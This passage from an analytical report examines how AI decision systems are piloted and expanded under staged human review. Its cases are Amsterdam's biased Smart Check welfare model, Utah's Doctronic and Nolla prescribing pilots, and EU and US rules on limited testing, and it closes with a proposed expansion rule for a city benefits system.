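| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| All applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse on the other three. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. When groups differ in how many cases merit investigation, closing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another.

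To correct the bias, the city changed the weight of each past case in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. The two groups' shares of wrongful flags became almost equal. The city did not try to correct any other bias, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

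The city then used the corrected model on every incoming application for about three months in 2023 (June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, April to July according to the register). The model missed all four aims. It was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, and the share that proved justified was about the same as for caseworkers.

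The register lists September 2023 as the end of use. According to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, the city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot. The group's overview, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, reports that officials dropped the project altogether in autumn 2024. These dates may mark three stages of the city's withdrawal. By then the city had spent hundreds of thousands of euros, and political pressure had grown.

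### Why the correction did not hold

The model was trained on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the people they screened. A model trained on such a sample greatly overestimates how common problems are, so a cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

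The same mismatch can undo a fairness correction. The share of a group that is wrongly flagged equals the share with nothing to investigate multiplied by the rate at which the model flags those people. The figures in the table imply that 53 percent of Dutch applicants and 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants in that data had nothing to investigate. If a correction reduces wrongful flags to 15 percent of all applicants in each group, the model must be flagging 28 percent of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 37 percent of the non-Dutch ones. If 90 percent of live applicants in both groups have nothing to investigate, the same model would wrongly flag about 25 percent of all Dutch applicants and 34 percent of all non-Dutch applicants.

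This calculation shows how equality on old data can vanish in live use, but it predicts the opposite of the gap seen in Amsterdam, where Dutch applicants fared worse. Something else must have contributed. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from earlier ones in ways that made the new weights too strong. The city also admitted that its labels left room for subjective interpretation, so the investigators of 2023 may have judged cases differently. Chance may also have played a part. If 15 percent of men and 18.3 percent of women were wrongly flagged, the city would need roughly 1,000 of each to conclude that a gap of that size was unlikely to be luck.

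Because Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, the city had no comparison group from the same months. Caseworkers had also wrongly selected more women than men, so it is hard to say whether women fared worse under the model than they would have without it. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have answered that question and halved the number of people exposed to an unproven model.

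The city was still right to stop live use, because it could not explain the new bias and the model offered no gain to offset it. A council of welfare recipients had sharply criticised the project beforehand, and its members could fairly say that the pilot confirmed their fears. Whether to repair the model and run it silently on new applications was a separate choice that depended as much on money and politics as on the evidence.

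Other cities could easily miss the lesson of the Smart Check pilot because the register entry leaves out its results. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists its expected advantages, including that it assesses applications better than staff do.

### Utah's phases and reports

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, in which the state agrees not to enforce certain rules against companies testing products under supervision. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system has renewed prescriptions in Utah since January 2026. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label of their medicine, answer questions about side effects and other drugs, and pay $4. The system can renew about 190 common medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a treatment, change one or handle controlled substances, and it must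 pass unclear cases to a physician.

Published accounts disagree about how closely physicians check it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a review of the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10 percent of cases in the second phase. The signed text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, supports neither account. It counts patients, over all medicines together:

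| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review |

The parties can amend the agreement in writing, so the count by groups of medicines may come from a later change. That would be an improvement, because 250 patients spread over 190 medicines average little more than one per medicine.

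Every month Doctronic must report how many requests its system accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician and the system agreed. The report must also cover complaints and include a random sample of cases with the personal details removed. If the company learns of any harm from a renewal, it must tell the state. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

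The agreement names benchmarks for each phase, such as the rate of agreement with physicians, but sets no pass marks. A reader can't tell whether 91 percent agreement with physicians is enough to move to phase two, or whether 80 percent would be.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members called for its immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment on dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for years. The American College of Physicians raised a similar concern about renewing prescriptions without a physician's review at the time.

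The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They added that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in phase one before phase two can begin, a condition that is not in the agreement. They also invited the board to review the data with them.

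This addressed the board's immediate concern better than its concern about what would come later. Physician review made phase one fairly safe, but the pilot was meant to find out whether the state could relax that review.

The objections changed the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May proposed that Doctronic remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients on blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician after about 90 days. Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their health records or accept a free video appointment, and record why any patients declined. It would also have to delete a clause in its terms of service that disclaimed liability for malpractice. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, lists changes including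 the removal of one drug, new requirements on health records and clearer terms on liability.

These fixes were sensible, but they made the service somewhat different from the one that produced the early results. For blood thinners in particular, the count of reviewed patients should start again.

### Five months of results

In May the state published figures for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system referred the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician, who judged the referral appropriate in 69 percent of those cases and overcautious in 31 percent.

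Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If it had consisted of 200 requests, 91 percent agreement on 144 recommendations (72 percent of the requests) would be compatible with a true rate from 85 to 95 percent. Nonalgorithmic reports a later count of 2,317 refill requests from January through September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600, citing data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the broadcaster KUER published. That is about a quarter, far below 72 percent, perhaps because the earlier percentages left out requests that failed at an earlier step, such as the identity check.

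In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase one seven months after its launch, and no later account clearly places it in phase two. The state seems to have treated 250 patients as a minimum, which is the safer reading. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written after about three months, reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits yet.

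### Whether physicians' agreement is a sound measure

Doctronic's own physicians produced the agreement figures. Agreement is a useful measure because it is available within days, whereas harm from a wrong renewal may take months to appear, and because it compares the system with the people who would otherwise do the work. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and agreement between reviewers is a fairer standard than perfection.

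A high rate of agreement can nevertheless mean very little if physicians approve most requests anyway. If "overcautious" means that the physician would have renewed the prescription, the published percentages imply that physicians favoured renewal in roughly 0.72 × 91 + 0.28 × 31 = 74 percent of all cases. A program that approved everything would have agreed with them equally often. Doctronic's system agreed with them in 0.72 × 91 + 0.28 × 69 = 85 percent of cases, which is better than approving everything, but by less than the figure of 91 percent suggests.

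Another published figure makes the system look better than the review procedure justifies. As Fierce Healthcare describes it, a second physician looked at a case only when the first had asked for more information. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Nonalgorithmic reports that the company has publicly cited 97 percent agreement, apparently the same figure. If a second physician had also reviewed the approvals and objected to 5 percent of them, both physicians would have accepted at most about 86 percent of the renewals.

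The reviewers also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney disease, neither the system nor the physician would know, so they would agree and both be wrong. Reviewers who see a recommendation first are prone to automation bias, and employees of the company have a reason to find that its product works.

Utah has responded by asking for outside validation. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation. According to the slides, one has now begun, and in October Stevens (2026) reported on outside evaluators for the wider programme in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The evaluators would be most useful if they gave physicians with no tie to the company a random sample of cases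 with the patients' full health records, and hid the AI's recommendation until the physicians had decided. They should also follow the patients for several months and compare them with similar people who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way. That comparison will be difficult because, according to the state's memorandum, the users select themselves to an unknown degree.

### Nolla, and how far clean cases go

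On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI issues initial prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), reflects what the state had learned from Doctronic. It forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability in its terms of service and lets the company share anonymised data with state-vetted outside auditors. Its twelve-month period begins when patients can use the service, whereas Doctronic's began at signing, more than two months before launch.

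The rule of three shows what each stage could prove if no serious failure occurred.

| Point reached | Clean cases | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per 100,000 patients at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, end of approval in advance | 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| Doctronic, end of phase one | 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| Nolla, end of full review afterwards | 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| Doctronic, end of phase two | 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |

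Nolla's stages are smaller, although choosing a first treatment takes more judgment than renewing an old one. This is defensible because its worst likely outcomes are less serious. A 3 percent failure rate might be tolerable if the result is irritated skin, but 1.2 percent would be intolerable if the result is internal bleeding. The risk also varies by medicine within the Doctronic pilot. If 12 of the first 250 patients took blood thinners and none were harmed, the failure rate for that group could still be as high as 22 percent.

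"Clean" also needs a careful definition. In phase one, a physician can correct a bad recommendation before it reaches the pharmacy, so 250 unharmed patients are evidence about the system and the physician together, but only weak evidence about the system alone. Patients in phase two are the first to receive renewals that nobody has checked in advance, so only 1,000 of the 1,250 cases bear directly on unsupervised use, and the upper limit for those cases is 0.3 percent.

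Phase three would be slow to find rare errors. Suppose the system renews 500 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000. Sampling 5 percent of renewals would give a 26 percent chance of including at least one such error within a year, and sampling 10 percent would give a 45 percent chance.

Utah's programme is growing. In *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, Vaidya (2026) counts three new pilots that could eventually run without human review, and in its slides the state asks the medical board for help with about 40 more proposals. On 24 November the state published a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft's definition of "meaningful review" excludes checking only a sample, checking after the output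 has reached the patient, and review by a clinician with too many outputs or too little time. Systems without meaningful review could operate only under an agreement with the state. Doctronic's second and third phases have no meaningful review by that definition.

### Legal routes for limited use in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act offers two routes for testing a high-risk system before it reaches the market. One is the regulatory sandbox. Article 57 requires each member state to set up at least one, and the amendments of 2026 moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The provider and a national authority agree on a plan, which may include supervised tests in real conditions, and the authority writes a report at the end. The authority can suspend the tests if it finds significant risks that nobody can reduce. A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith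 faces no fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage. Article 58 covers how sandboxes admit participants and operate.

Article 59 lets providers reuse personal data in a sandbox for certain public purposes, including better public services, but only if the processing does not lead to decisions affecting the people whose data is used. This would suit silent running on old benefit files but not a live pilot.

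Article 60 allows tests in real conditions outside a sandbox for the uses listed in Annex III. The provider must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority, get its approval and register the test. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without disadvantage.

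Benefits applicants who need rent money may not feel free to refuse consent, so the city would have to offer an ordinary review that is just as fast. Those who agree may also have simpler claims than those who decline, the same self-selection problem as in Utah. If one applicant in five agreed, the city would collect 10,000 cases in six months, a third of what it needs to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

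These routes cover systems that are not yet on the market. If the city buys a finished product and uses it in one district, the Act treats this as ordinary use. From December 2027 the logging and oversight duties will apply in full, even if the city calls the project a pilot.

US federal policy is more lenient towards pilots. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI to follow minimum practices, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency can run a pilot without following all of these practices if the pilot is limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks it, and people can opt in with proper notice where possible. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable.

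This exemption is defensible because an agency can hardly finish assessing real effects before it has observed any. But monitoring is the one practice a pilot can't skip, because without it the pilot produces no evidence. The memorandum also gives no figure for "limited", so an agency that doesn't fix an end date at the start could extend a pilot repeatedly and never meet the full requirements.

### An expansion rule for the benefits system

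The hypothetical city could avoid most of these problems by writing its rule before the first live application. Utah loosens review in phases as the number of patients grows, so a rise in errors could come from either change. The city should add districts or reduce review, but not both at the same time.

This example assumes ten districts with 10,000 applications a year each. In the early stages, a second caseworker checks every payment hold before it takes effect.

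| Stage | Where and how long | Check on holds | What the stage adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All districts, silently, 3 months | None, as nobody sees the output | Accuracy and broken data connections in every district |
| 2 | One district, 3 months | Second caseworker, before every hold | Caseworkers' reactions, overrides and complaints |
| 3 | Four districts, 6 months | The same | Differences between districts, and gaps between groups |
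| 4 | The same four, 9 months | Second caseworker checks one hold in five, afterwards | Whether a single review is safe enough |
| 5 | All districts | As in stage 4 | The full workload |

The city should draw the four districts by lot, so that the other six can serve as the comparison group that Amsterdam lacked. Stage 4 lasts nine months so that the four districts can supply 30,000 applications under the lighter review. If there are no serious failures among them, the city can rule out a serious failure rate above 1 in 10,000. The clean cases from stages 2 and 3 do not count towards the 30,000, because a second caseworker backed up each hold. The city should then wait three months before stage 5, since evictions take time. The whole sequence takes two years.

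The limits below are choices, not statistical facts, and the city should publish them with its reasons.

| Measure | Needed for expansion | Forces a return to fuller review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations in a random audit of 820 files | 51 or fewer | 65 or more |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged, by group | No group more than 25% above the others | Any group 50% above the others |
| Errors that caseworkers catch in 200 planted files | 140 or more | Fewer than 100 |
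| Age of the oldest unreviewed flag | Two working days | More than five working days |
| Serious harm after a wrongful hold | None | One case |

If a result falls between the two columns, the expansion halts but the current stage continues. An audit of this size detects a rise in the error rate from 5 to 7 percent about four times in five, and takes about one staff-year of work.

Comparing error rates between groups takes time because it requires many applicants. If about 2.5 percent of applicants are wrongly flagged, the city needs about 11,000 women and 11,000 men for an 80 percent chance of detecting a relative difference of a quarter between their rates. Stages 2 and 3 together supply 22,500 applicants. For smaller groups, the city will have to pool more stages or report that it can detect only larger differences. It should compare every group it can lawfully identify, not just those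 for which earlier tests found bias. Amsterdam had corrected only for nationality, and its pilot wrongly flagged women more often than men.

A panel with an auditor, a caseworker, a representative of claimants and an outside statistician could decide whether to expand, with a published vote at the end of each stage. The provider and the project's managers should not make that decision. Pausing should be easier than expanding. The head of any district should be able to return that district to the fuller check on the same day, and the auditor alone should be able to do so for the whole city. Either could act for any reason, even one the table does not list, but only the panel can lift the pause. If the panel has not voted by the end date, the system goes back to silent running, so that the pilot cannot become permanent through inaction.

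A new scoring model, cut-off or source of data first goes through silent running, and the count of clean cases restarts for every claim it affects. A harmful failure still counts after it has been repaired. The city can freeze its scoring formula for two years, but the supplier of the language model may retire the old version sooner, and the city may then never finish a stage with the system it began with. The contract should therefore guarantee that version until the end of stage 4.

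Critics will object that two years is too long if the system gets money to people faster. The panel could shorten the first stages when results are clearly good, but not stage 4, whose length depends on the failure rate the city wants to rule out. If the council is willing to accept a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, stage 4 can be half as long. Elected councillors should make that decision openly, because it is about how many evictions to risk.

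The city also has to be able to return to fuller review. If each of the 40 flags a day at full scale leads to a hold, it needs four trained people who can start on the second checks the next morning. Unless it keeps them available, for example by rotating caseworkers through the sample checks, the caseworkers will have to fit 40 more checks a day into their ordinary work, and the fuller review will not be done in practice.
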